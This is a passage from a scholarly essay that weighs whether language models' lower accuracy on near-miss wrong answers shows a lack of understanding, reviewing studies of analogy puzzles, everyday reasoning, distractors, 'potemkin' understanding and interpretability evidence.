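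Both sides are partly right. Solving the example takes two steps: recognising that w is one place after k, and finding the letter one place after r. Lewis and Mitchell checked the second step. For the first, Webb and colleagues report that GPT-4 identified the interval between two letters only 10.8% of the time. GPT-4 apparently failed at measuring intervals, which people can do by glancing at the list, without counting.

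The code experiment suggests that difficulty with counting lowered GPT-4's score, but the evidence is imperfect because the code also turned an unfamiliar puzzle into a familiar one about numbers, as Webb and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that people also solve new problems by recasting them. Millière and Rathkopf would excuse GPT-4's failure only if measuring an interval in a new ordering is separate from reasoning by analogy. The two teams disagree about whether it is, and more accuracy scores would not settle the question. Trouble counting letters also cannot explain why the models lost accuracy on the digit matrices, which had no alphabet.

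Webb and colleagues' human results weaken the claim that people stay equally accurate. They tested 99 people on one-step puzzles and 97 others on two-step puzzles, all in the shuffled alphabet, and the second group did clearly worse. Hodel and West's students did well on two-step puzzles, but they had seen an extra example that used the shuffled alphabet. Webb and colleagues' participants had seen only one example, which didn't use it. This may account for part of the difference between the two studies.

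Another complication is that many of these puzzles have more than one reasonable answer. Suppose x k l y w changes to x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the puzzle's alphabetical order, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. For h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h, while swapping gives h a q r j. The answer key marks the second answer as wrong. About 39% of people's errors in an earlier study by Lewis and Mitchell followed a valid alternative rule like this, as did 38% of the errors by GPT-4 with code.

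### Newer models on the same puzzles

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave the shuffled-alphabet puzzles to five newer models, with 600 puzzles at each interval:

| Model | One-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
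| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in Webb and colleagues' study scored 51.5% on the two-step puzzles, lower than four of the five models. Long and colleagues tested no new participants, and they used a single shuffled alphabet that had been public since 2023. They also didn't repeat the puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, so we don't know how much the shuffling lowered each model's score. It can't have lowered GPT-5.4's score much, though, because that model still got 99.2%.

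The answer key may partly explain the weaker results. At the two-step interval, Qwen3.8-27B scored 3% and GLM-5.3 scored 7% on puzzles that require repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. GPT-4 with code made ten errors on puzzles of this type, and Webb and colleagues found that all ten followed a valid alternative rule. Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the key, so they would have marked such answers wrong.

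The letter-string result was strong evidence for the asymmetry in GPT-3 and in GPT-4 without code. It does not hold for the best models of 2026, and results range from 29.5% to 97.3% depending on the model tested.

### From written answers to choices

Solvers wrote their own answers to the letter and digit puzzles, so the results show the effect of unfamiliar problems, not of tempting wrong options. They support premise 1 by showing that people can apply a simple rule in an unfamiliar setting, which they must also do to reject an answer that is almost right. The results are less directly relevant to premise 2. In a multiple-choice version of the worked example, t n j s would be a natural hard negative, but solvers could also check each option against the alphabet, which might make the puzzle easier.

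Lewis and Mitchell included one multiple-choice task. They gave people and GPT-4 a story and asked which of two others was the better analogy, or whether both were equally good. In one story, a mule sees some pears, guesses that they are rotten and wants to find out, but can't reach them. In the right answer, a girl suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to check, but can't afford them. In the wrong answer, she wants the records, can't afford them and then decides that they are probably boring. The wrong answer is a hard negative because it has the same girl, records and disappointment, but a different order of cause and effect.

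GPT-4 got all 18 of these problems right when the correct story came first and 13 right when it came second. People scored 78% in both orders. GPT-4's average was still higher, at 86%.

Lewis and Mitchell then reworded the correct stories. In the originals, the right answer often matched the first story sentence by sentence, so anyone could find it by comparing the wording. Without that resemblance, GPT-4 fell from 86% to 72% and people fell from 78% to 70%. Taking chance as 50%, people kept 70% of their above-chance accuracy and GPT-4 kept 62%. With only 36 answers from GPT-4 in each condition, that difference could easily be luck. When the test involved choosing between close options, people lost nearly as large a share of their above-chance accuracy as the model did.

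### One changed word in an everyday scene

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) gives the strongest evidence that people don't stay accurate when a problem changes. The study gave 142 people and 46 models 433 short questions about ordinary events. In one, soup is on the stove, Ali turns the stove on, and the reader has to complete the sentence "The soup gets BLANK" with "warmer" or "colder". Nearly everybody chooses "warmer". If the soup is on the table instead, the intended answer is "colder", because the stove no longer heats it, but both people and models often still chose "warmer".

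Both versions offer the same options but have different correct answers. In the second, the wrong option is tempting because stoves usually heat soup. The two versions are therefore much like an easy and a hard negative.

The questions fell into eleven categories, including changes in an object's state, changes in its position, and directions such as left or north. Each also came in a reversed form that gave the outcome and asked for the cause. In the soup example, people read that the soup gets colder and had to say whether it was on the table or the stove. They did well in this form, which involves the same facts.

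Each person answered 55 questions. For each one, they read the question, pressed a key to reveal two options and picked the likelier one. Studdiford and Lupyan excluded 20 of the original 162 participants for failing attention checks or answering too fast. The remaining 142 averaged 71% correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%. Many of the smaller models did worse than people. Gemma-4-12B, the model whose answers most resembled people's, scored 61%.

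Two pairs of categories allow a direct comparison of easy and hard versions. People were right 92% of the time when an action changed an object's state, and 79% of the time when a small alteration meant that the change no longer followed. For changes of position, the figures were 88% and 70%. People therefore kept 69% of their above-chance accuracy for changes of state and 53% for changes of position, so Premise 1 is false for these questions.

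Irrelevant details also affected people's answers. When asked whether Ali was still north or south of something after turning around, people did better if it was a distant city (64%) than if it was a nearby object such as a painting (58%). In another set of questions that varied only the object, 79% of people said that coffee on the table would get colder when Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew.

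Carelessness does not explain these errors well. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group, of either 49 or 70 people (the paper gives both numbers), and later in the session repeated the questions each person had missed. People often made the same mistake and wrote a justification for it. First and second scores had a moderate correlation of 0.60. A careless person would also repeat about half of their errors on two-option questions by chance, so the written justifications are better evidence than the repetition.

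### Whether the answers were really wrong

Studdiford and Lupyan admit that the questions are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked for the more likely answer and not the correct one. But this doesn't remove the ambiguity. A reader who learns that Ali turned on the stove may reasonably assume that this matters to the soup, since people don't usually mention irrelevant events. The reader may picture stew on a table as a pot that Ali is about to heat, and coffee as a cup that somebody has already poured. If over 99% of people give the same answer, they have probably understood the question differently from its writers, and a score near zero is then weak evidence about their grasp of heat.

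Some questions may also have had faulty answer keys. The paper lists sample questions with the correct answer first. In one, a box is east of Ali, Ali turns around, and the first answer says the box is now west of Ali, though it would still be to the east. In another, Milwaukee is south of Mark, who goes west. He must then be northwest of Milwaukee, but the options are "northeast" and "southeast". These may be misprints in the paper that the people tested never saw. If they were in the test, they would have lowered human scores in two of the three compass-direction categories, which were among the hardest.

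The high scores of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 suggest that most of the keyed answers were defensible if the questions were read literally. The scores may also mean that these models read the questions more literally than people do. The models' higher totals alone do not show that they lost less accuracy than people did between the easy and hard versions.

Ambiguous wording is a good excuse for wrong answers from both people and the smaller models. Across the 22 combinations of category and question form, Gemma-4-12B's preference for the right answer closely tracked human accuracy (a correlation of 0.89). If a cooperative reading of the stove question excuses a person who answers "warmer", the same answer from a model is poor evidence that it doesn't understand stoves.

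### How far people and models match patterns

Studdiford and Lupyan go further and conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching when they reason about everyday events. They mean that the whole scene, including its irrelevant details, prompts the answer. The alternative is to reason from a "world model", an internal representation of how things work that applies equally to stew and coffee.

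To support this, they examined the internal parts of openly available models, concentrating on attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. For each question, they wrote some variants that should change the answer, such as replacing "north" with "south", and others that should not, such as replacing "painting" with "mountain". They then proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the original question through the model.
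2. They replaced the output of one attention head with its output from a variant, and measured how far the model's preference between the two answers shifted.
3. They repeated this for every head, and so separated heads that responded mainly to content from heads that responded mainly to the abstract relation.
4. They switched off more and more heads of one kind and checked how closely the model's answers still followed people's.

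Switching off the content heads quickly made the model less like people. Switching off the heads for abstract relations had less effect than switching off heads at random. This is good evidence that content-sensitive parts of these models produce the human-like pattern of answers. However, switching off the content heads also reduced accuracy more, and these heads tend to come early in the network, so later stages depend on them. Some of the lost resemblance may therefore result from general damage.

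The conclusion about people is less secure, because nobody examined or switched off anything in a person's brain, and two systems can make the same errors for different reasons. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can form abstract models, and note that a person who gives a wrong answer about the painting can step back and see the mistake. They also could not examine or switch off parts of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1. These were the most accurate models and among those less like people, so the finding may not apply to them.

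### Believable wrong answers

Psychologists have long known that people reason worse when logic conflicts with their beliefs. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) compared people with several models of the time on three tasks that test for this effect. A content effect is a difference in accuracy between problems with the same logical form but different subject matter.

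In the first and simplest task, people and models were told "If puddles are bigger than seas" and had to choose between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". Both groups did well and showed no clear loss of accuracy, even though the wrong option is true in the real world and so should have been tempting.

The second task was to judge whether an argument was logically valid. One such argument is that every student reads and some readers write essays, so some students must write essays. The conclusion is believable, but it does not follow, since the readers who write essays might not be students. Far fewer people miss the same flaw when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors". In an older experiment that Lampinen and colleagues describe, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. In the new comparison, people and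 all the models were less accurate when the argument was invalid but its conclusion was believable, or the reverse.

In the third task, the Wason selection task, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The goal is to pick the cards you must turn over to test the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break the rule. Most people choose 3 instead of 7, and in an earlier study even academic mathematicians were right less than half the time. People do much better if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Models also did better with realistic rules, and the larger ones generally outscored people.

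A tempting wrong answer thus did little harm to the accuracy of people or models when the logic was simple, but it lowered both when the logic was hard. The first task fits premise 1, and the other two count against it. People are reliable on some hard items and poor on others, so anyone who treats their accuracy on hard items as the mark of understanding has to specify which items.

### Irrelevant information

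Researchers can also make a problem harder by adding irrelevant information. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) summarises a 2023 study by Shi and colleagues, who did this with school mathematics problems. Even one irrelevant sentence made models fail at problems they had solved without it.

Models that reason before answering can still be distracted. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added unhelpful text to the prompts of eleven tests. A random document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score by 9%, while text written to resemble the question lowered it by 38%. They call the second kind a "hard negative", but they added it to the prompt and did not offer it as an answer. Misleading text is harder to dismiss when the answer has to come from the text in the prompt. The model dropped from 84% to 33% on questions that require combining facts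 from several documents, but only from 88% to 83% on competition mathematics.

Distractors do less harm when they are plainly separate from the problem. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open models on a four-step deduction with irrelevant rules added. Most stayed accurate with 32 extra rules and several were still perfect with 128, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 14B fell to 65% accuracy with 64. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) surrounded a problem with other problems and varied how similar they were. Similar distractors hurt five open models most on analogies, where each distractor suggested a competing rule. They did no harm when the names in the question showed which facts were relevant.

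Reasoning can even make a distraction worse. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) compared models trained to reason about pictures with the models they were built from. The reasoning models mentioned irrelevant details of a picture more often, particularly in their wrong answers, and often treated those details as evidence.

Research on schoolchildren is mixed on whether irrelevant numbers cause similar trouble. Hickendorff (2021), in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, tested 444 Dutch pupils from third to sixth grade. One problem asked how many of 684 cyclists finished a race if 248 dropped out. Another version added that the cyclists came from 10 countries. Hickendorff had expected the extra number to cause mistakes, especially among younger pupils, but accuracy did not differ between the two versions in any grade.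 By contrast, *Word problems*, a review of research on what makes such problems difficult, concludes that extra information lowers students' accuracy because they believe they should use every number.

The disagreement may come from differences in the kind of extra information. A pupil subtracting one number of cyclists from another has no obvious use for a number of countries, but an additional number of cyclists would be more tempting. The adults in Studdiford and Lupyan's study faced a tempting distraction. Turning on the stove was irrelevant because the soup was on the table, but it fitted a familiar story in which the soup gets warm.

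## Whether losing accuracy on hard items shows a lack of understanding

Suppose a fair test does find the asymmetry, so that people and a model both reject the summary about a volcano, but only the people reliably reject the one that names Paul Reyes instead of Maria Dent. The argument would then rest on premise 4, that a system that understood the material would not lose accuracy this way. Whether that is true depends partly on what understanding is, which researchers disagree about.

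### Why near misses seem to test understanding

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues describe hard negatives as options that discourage models from relying on biases and artefacts in the data. They add that recognising such options "may require profound understanding of the task". The reasoning is that shortcuts such as matching shared words fail when a wrong answer is nearly right, so any remaining accuracy should come from understanding.

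A simple model makes the assumptions visible. Suppose a test-taker understands a share *u* of the items and always gets those right. On the rest, it uses a shortcut that always works on easy items and is no better than guessing on hard ones. If *c* is the chance level, then

accuracy on hard items = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *c*

and so *u* = (accuracy − *c*) / (1 − *c*). A model that scored 70% on hard items with two options would understand 40% of them. But GPT-4's below-chance score on the XSUM summaries would give a negative *u*, which is impossible. At least one assumption must have been wrong there. A shortcut that works on easy items may do worse than guessing on hard ones, as a preference for polished wording could.

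Hard negatives can also leave other shortcuts, such as caption length in SugarCrepe, or add a demand that has little to do with the subject, such as tracking details in a very long document. Accuracy on hard items is usually better evidence of understanding than accuracy on easy ones, but only if the testers removed the shortcuts without adding new obstacles.

### Success in new situations

Melanie Mitchell ran the larger shuffled-alphabet study with Martha Lewis. She told a scientific meeting in Denver that reliably doing the right thing in a new situation is "the core of what understanding actually means", according to Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*. She thinks people manage this because they have concepts, mental models of categories, situations and events that let them predict the results of actions they have never tried. As evidence,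 she cited the gap between people and GPT models in the shuffled-alphabet study.

If understanding means reliability in new situations, premise 4 is almost true by definition for hard negatives that are new to the model. But a hard negative may be familiar. A summary with a swapped name is harder to reject than a summary of an unrelated topic, yet the model's training data may have included thousands of swapped names.

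Reliability also comes in degrees. Lewis and Mitchell's participants did much worse when a puzzle had an added complication, so if reliability is the standard, people understood the puzzles only partly. By the same standard, GPT-5.4, which solved nearly all of the shuffled-alphabet puzzles, understands them better than most people do. Mitchell could reply that the alphabet was no longer new to the model.

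*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the debate, uses the term "ability-based" for views on which good behaviour is enough for understanding. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a similar view, attributing "functional understanding in bounded domains" to current models, but not the kind that comes from having a body and learning continually from experience. It recommends asking which tasks a model can reliably perform. On views like these, a drop in accuracy narrows the range of situations in which a model understands, without reducing that range to nothing.

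### Whether models misunderstand as people do

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on which errors a model makes than on how many. It begins with why exams work for people. An exam can test understanding of a subject with only a few of the possible questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of predictable ways. Somebody who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake.

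They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each possible example *x* as valid (1) or invalid (0), and write *f*\* for the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that no person could get right while misunderstanding the concept. For every interpretation *f* that people might hold,

if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in the keystone, then *f* = *f*\*.

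A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every keystone question correctly but still misinterprets the concept. The name comes from the sham villages that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

On this view, if models pass the easy items but fail the hard ones, this mainly shows that a high score on the easy items is poor evidence that a model understands. The same easy items are still a good test for people if those who pass them nearly always pass the hard ones too.

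To look for potemkins, the team asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still misjudged whether an example fitted it about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also failed 40% of the tasks that required writing an example and 40% of those that required editing one. In the best-known case, GPT-4o explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem must rhyme, completed such a poem by pairing "out" with "soft", and then correctly said that these words do not rhyme.

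The team picked out failures that they judged a person who understood the concept would avoid, but they did not measure how well people perform these tasks. The rhyme is a convincing example, but other tasks were harder. One type required a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those in which no player can gain without another losing) and no repeated numbers. Many people who can define Pareto optimality would probably get that wrong on the first try.

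By definition, people also cannot have potemkin understanding. If a student recites the definition of a haiku and then cannot recognise one, then under the framework the definition was not a keystone. Whether correct definitions are a keystone for people is therefore a factual question that only human scores on the same tasks could answer. Mancoridis and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that we might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before trusting the student's definition. When they simulated a stricter keystone that included some correct judgements of examples, the models did only modestly better on further examples.

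The team also had each model judge examples it had written. About 32% of the time, GPT-4o's verdict contradicted what it had set out to write, compared with about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. So this kind of incoherence was already rare in some models in 2025.

Newer models still apply concepts unevenly. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran twelve such tests on ten models. In one, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer its own question. All the specific options should now have been wrong, and some were presumably near misses. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31, though with wide margins of error. A low score could mean that the model rewrote the question badly or answered it badly. When models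 only had to give a valid example of a concept and then recognise it, the average score was 0.89.

Consistency doesn't prove understanding either. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the models' consistency with how often they repeated medical errors that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models made more of these errors, even after adjusting for scores on medical exam questions. This is a correlation across only ten models, and consistency did not predict which concepts a given model would get wrong. But the result fits the idea that a model can make the same mistake every time, as a model would if it chose the Reyes summary in every format.

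### What produces the answer

Two systems can give the same answer for different reasons, so some philosophers look inside the model. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected. They distinguish three levels of it in models:

- Conceptual understanding means having one internal representation that links many descriptions of the same thing. For example, one pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures.
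- Understanding the state of the world means linking such representations into facts and updating them as things change.
- Principled understanding means having a general procedure that replaces a collection of memorised facts.

Their main evidence for the middle level is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to continue written records of Othello games without ever seeing a board or the rules. Researchers trained a second program to read the position of the discs from the model's internal activity, and it got as few as 1.7% of the squares wrong. When the researchers altered the activity that represented a disc, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board, so it was using its internal board and not just storing it.

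Researchers could run the same test on the Harwick passage. They could look for an internal link between Maria Dent and the argument about repair costs, change it so that the argument is linked to Paul Reyes instead, and see whether the model switched to the Reyes summary. If it did, the model would have been choosing its summary based on who made which argument.

On this account, a drop in accuracy only suggests that a model lacks understanding, because it can have the right mechanism and not always use it. Othello-GPT relied less on its internal representation of the board in the last moves of a game. The researchers suspected that simple rules were good enough once few squares were left. A model that fails on hard negatives may have no representation of who argued what, or it may have one but choose its answers by a simpler rule.

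### Several mechanisms behind one answer

Queloz and Beckmann (2026) revise their earlier account in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. They argue that we wrongly expect understanding to be in one place inside a system and to show in everything the system does. They compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day and communicate only through notes left on a table. Some jurors are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner, but the jury must deliver a single verdict.

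When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, for example, one pathway estimated that the answer was near 92, and another worked out that it ended in 5. Neither could solve the problem alone, but together they gave 95. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that finding a crude rule of thumb inside a model does not show a lack of understanding, because the rule may be one part of a sound method.

They call an internal mechanism sound if its structure matches the parts of the subject that matter for the task, so that it would give reliable answers if it determined the output. A model understands what it is doing in a particular case if it has a sound mechanism, the case activates that mechanism, the model applies it correctly, and the mechanism determines the output. They also distinguish the *depth* of a model's understanding, meaning how accurate and general the mechanism is, from its *hold*, meaning how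 reliably the mechanism controls what the model does.

A drop in accuracy on hard items could come from a lack of understanding or from a failure to use it reliably. Vafa and colleagues trained a small model on the routes of Manhattan taxis. It nearly always made legal turns but did badly when forced to take detours, and they concluded that it had not come close to learning the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later found an accurate map inside the model. It made errors because it marked the taxi's position on that map too weakly on unfamiliar routes. In another case, language models failed almost completely at matching brackets because unreliable components outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable components raised accuracy to nearly 100%.

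This is strong evidence that a model can fail at a task and still have the ability to do it. But most of the cases come from small models, and each required a detailed investigation, so they do not show how often failures on hard negatives have this kind of cause. By the account's definition, a model that picks the Reyes summary is still not acting on an understanding of the passage at that moment, even if it has a sound mechanism. The drop in accuracy is therefore evidence of either shallow understanding or a sound mechanism with a weak hold on the model's answers, and accuracy scores alone cannot distinguish between them.

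### A taster and her forger

A critic of premise 4 can argue that a model's drop in accuracy on hard items may show that it misses fine distinctions in one respect, not that it generally lacks understanding. Suppose a wine taster can name the region and year of almost any bottle, and a forger tries thousands of blends on her and keeps the hundred that fool her. She would probably do very badly on those hundred because they were selected for fooling her. Nobody would conclude that she knows nothing about wine, since each blend shows only that there is some difference she cannot taste.

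However, what the taster's mistake shows depends on what the forger changed. If the blends differ from the real wine by a trace of one compound, she has reached the limit of her palate. But if the forger aged cheap wine in oak barrels and she took it for wine from a great vineyard, she may have been judging by the oak all along. That failure also casts doubt on her earlier successes, because judging by the oak could have produced them.

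Defenders of premise 4 can reply that hard negatives are like the oak. By definition they differ from the right answer in a detail that matters, and who argued what is part of what the Harwick passage means. This reply is good for swapped names but weaker for a small change of colour in a photograph. Even for names, the failure concerns one kind of fact, and a model that confuses Dent with Reyes may still know that the pool will close and why. Testers can check by asking about each fact separately, as Gandhi and colleagues did with image captions.

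The taster's case thus shows that we can't infer general ignorance from failure on chosen fakes, or expertise from success on ordinary bottles, since someone using the oak rule would also succeed on those bottles.

### A visitor with sharper eyes

Suppose a visitor can see colours that we cannot. She shows us pairs of bird pictures that look identical to us and asks which bird is ready to mate. We score 50% on these pairs, but we do well when the birds also differ in ways we can see. If she concluded that people have only a shallow grasp of birds, she would be mistaking a limit of our eyesight for a lack of understanding.

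She would be wrong, because we have the idea of mating but can't see the difference. She could find this out by recolouring the pictures so that we could see it. Her own perfect score proves little about what she understands, since she might have learned only that a certain colour goes with a certain answer. Noticing or missing a difference therefore doesn't show whether someone has the concept.

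Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, points out that many animals have an extra type of colour-detecting cell, so plumage that looks dull to us may be striking to a bird. He uses this to warn against dismissing a cue because people cannot see it. Ilyas and colleagues had found that some of the faint patterns that mislead image classifiers are useful for sorting ordinary photographs. A classifier that disagrees with people about an altered image may therefore be responding to a real pattern.

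Buckner also gives the best reply to this objection. A pattern can be predictive and still not belong to the thing we want to know about. He calls such a pattern an artifact, and distinguishes it from both signal and random noise. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light was coming from, but there was no flare in the scene. While living in Germany, Buckner had visual migraines only when cycling through a particular forest on sunny days, because of the flickering light. Whenever he saw the migraine's jagged shapes, he was in that forest, but the shapes were not part of it.

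He suggests two ways to tell artifacts from real features. Researchers can check whether very different methods find the same pattern, since an artifact of one method should not appear in the others. They can also change the pattern and see whether anything else changes. For example, migraine medicine would remove the jagged shapes a person sees but leave the forest unchanged. Neither test is conclusive, because what counts as an artifact depends partly on the purpose. Lens flares are usually treated as artifacts, but the director of a *Star Trek* film wanted them in his scenes.

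The objection is weak for hard negatives in text. The passage shows who argued what, so no hidden pattern in the Reyes summary could make it correct. A model might prefer that summary because it is better written. Good writing may well be a sign of good answers in general, but it is an artifact in Buckner's sense when the question is which summary is accurate.

### When people make the same mistakes

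In Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment, many people answered that soup on a table would get warmer when somebody turned on the stove. We wouldn't conclude from this that they know nothing about stoves. If people who understand something can still lose accuracy on hard questions about it, premise 4 is false as a strict rule.

Its defenders can reply that we excuse people's mistakes because we have other evidence that they understand. Somebody who gets the soup question wrong can still heat soup, and will usually see the mistake when someone points it out. Queloz and Beckmann note that, in people, the abilities to do a task, explain it and spot errors in it tend to go together. Models more often have one of these abilities without the others. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, explained its answer to 36 + 59 by describing carrying the one, but it had used a different method. A model's mistake may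 therefore be stronger evidence of poor understanding than the same mistake by a person.

This is a fair reply, but it means that the drop in accuracy now counts as evidence only alongside the other evidence. Researchers can collect that other evidence for models too, by asking a model to check its answer, explain it or solve a related problem. The contrast with people is also a matter of degree. Queloz and Beckmann cite research in which people who were confident that they understood a familiar device tried to explain it and found that they knew only fragments of how it worked.

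A weaker version of premise 4 survives, that a drop makes a lack of understanding more likely. How much more likely depends on how often systems that do understand show the same drop. Suppose we start out undecided, and that 90% of systems without understanding would show the drop but only 30% of systems with it. After seeing the drop, we should put the probability that understanding is missing at

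0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

If a confusing format would also cause the drop in 90% of systems that do understand, the probability stays at 50%, and the drop is not evidence either way. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why fair test conditions affect premise 4 as well as premise 3.

### A table that passes every test

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Beckmann and Queloz call it "Blockhead". A similar table could list every item in a test, easy or hard, next to its right answer. Its accuracy would be 100% on both kinds, with no drop on the hard items, yet it would understand nothing about swimming pools or councils. Good performance on hard negatives therefore does not prove understanding.

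Millière and Rathkopf argue that a table of memorised sums is not competent at addition because it cannot deal with a sum it does not contain. They say a model with a general method of adding would be competent even if people use a different method. They call the refusal to credit unfamiliar methods "mechanistic chauvinism".

A table that stores answers to only one test would fail on new items. A table covering every possible item would pass those too, so somebody who defines understanding purely as success in new situations would have to say that it understands, though somebody who looks at the mechanism would not. No such table could exist in practice. Even if each word of a 50-word passage had only ten sensible choices, the table would have to list 10⁵⁰ passages, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth.

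Real models can succeed for shallow reasons without a table. Queloz and Beckmann describe a version of GPT-2 that reliably judged whether film reviews were favourable. It relied partly on actors' names, because some appeared mostly in favourable reviews and others mostly in unfavourable ones. When researchers replaced a name with one from the other group, the model often reversed its verdict. Hard items expose a shortcut like this only if they change the cue the model uses. A review made harder by one misleading adjective would not test for this shortcut, because the actor's name would stay the same.

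### Whether training explains the drop

West and colleagues offer several hypotheses, for others to test, about why models might produce good text without understanding it. The main one is that training rewards understanding only where it helps a model reproduce text. They also suggest that a language model imitates the combined writing of many authors rather than an individual. It would then learn what is typical of documents, including their style, better than the details that a question about one document might depend on. Models are also trained on so much text that they can often reuse an existing solution where a person would have to reason. They estimate that an average reader would need more than 32 years to read Wikipedia alone.

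Independent work supports the idea that models learn the distinctions that training rewards. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a model will learn to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if this helps it predict the next word. Othello-GPT learned to track the board because legal moves depend on it, and apparently relied on this tracking less when simple rules were enough.

But prediction can teach facts as well as style, since a model continuing the report about Harwick would often need to know who had proposed the closure. The explanation implies a drop in accuracy only for distinctions that seldom help with prediction, and West and colleagues did not measure which those are. Davidson and colleagues also found that models could verify an invented fact before they could state it, which is evidence against the idea that producing text generally comes first.

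The explanation fits the image results even less well, because CLIP learned to match captions to pictures, not to produce either, and still lost accuracy when the wrong captions were almost correct. A broader explanation for both results is that models learn the distinctions their training requires. CLIP's training seldom required it to identify which object was red. If this is right, training that rewards choosing the correct answer from closely matched options should reduce the drop. Such training does often raise scores, though sometimes for other reasons.

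Even a correct explanation of this kind would not settle whether premise 4 is true. Buckner recalls the philosopher W. V. Quine's suggestion that evolution made people notice the similarities that were useful to their ancestors. People, too, may have learned to draw distinctions where doing so was useful, and we do not conclude from this that they lack understanding. The training objective can explain why a model misses certain details without showing whether it understands the rest.

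### What a drop in accuracy can support

A drop in accuracy on hard items can support several conclusions, listed here from weakest to strongest. Each needs more evidence than the one before.

1. The model is less accurate than people on these near misses. This requires correct answer keys, fair conditions and a comparison with individual people.
2. Near misses hurt the model more than they hurt people. This also requires matched easy and hard versions of the items, with easy versions on which neither side scores close to 100%.
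3. The model relies partly on cues that people do not use. Researchers would need to show that a change to some cue shifts the model's answers but not people's, on items that nobody chose because this model got them wrong.
4. A particular shortcut produced much of the model's success on the easy items. Researchers would have to identify the shortcut and remove or reverse it while leaving everything else alone, as they did with the actors' names.
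5. The model cannot reliably make a particular distinction, such as who argued what. The failure would have to recur with new items and in several formats, after practice and with time to reason.
6. The model has no mechanism for making that distinction. This requires evidence from inside the model. It is not enough that one expected mechanism is missing or inactive, because another may do the same job.
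7. The model does not understand the subject at all. It would have to fail at explaining, predicting, applying and spotting errors as well as at choosing answers. Anyone who draws this conclusion about a model that still beats chance on the hard items must also explain why those successes do not count.
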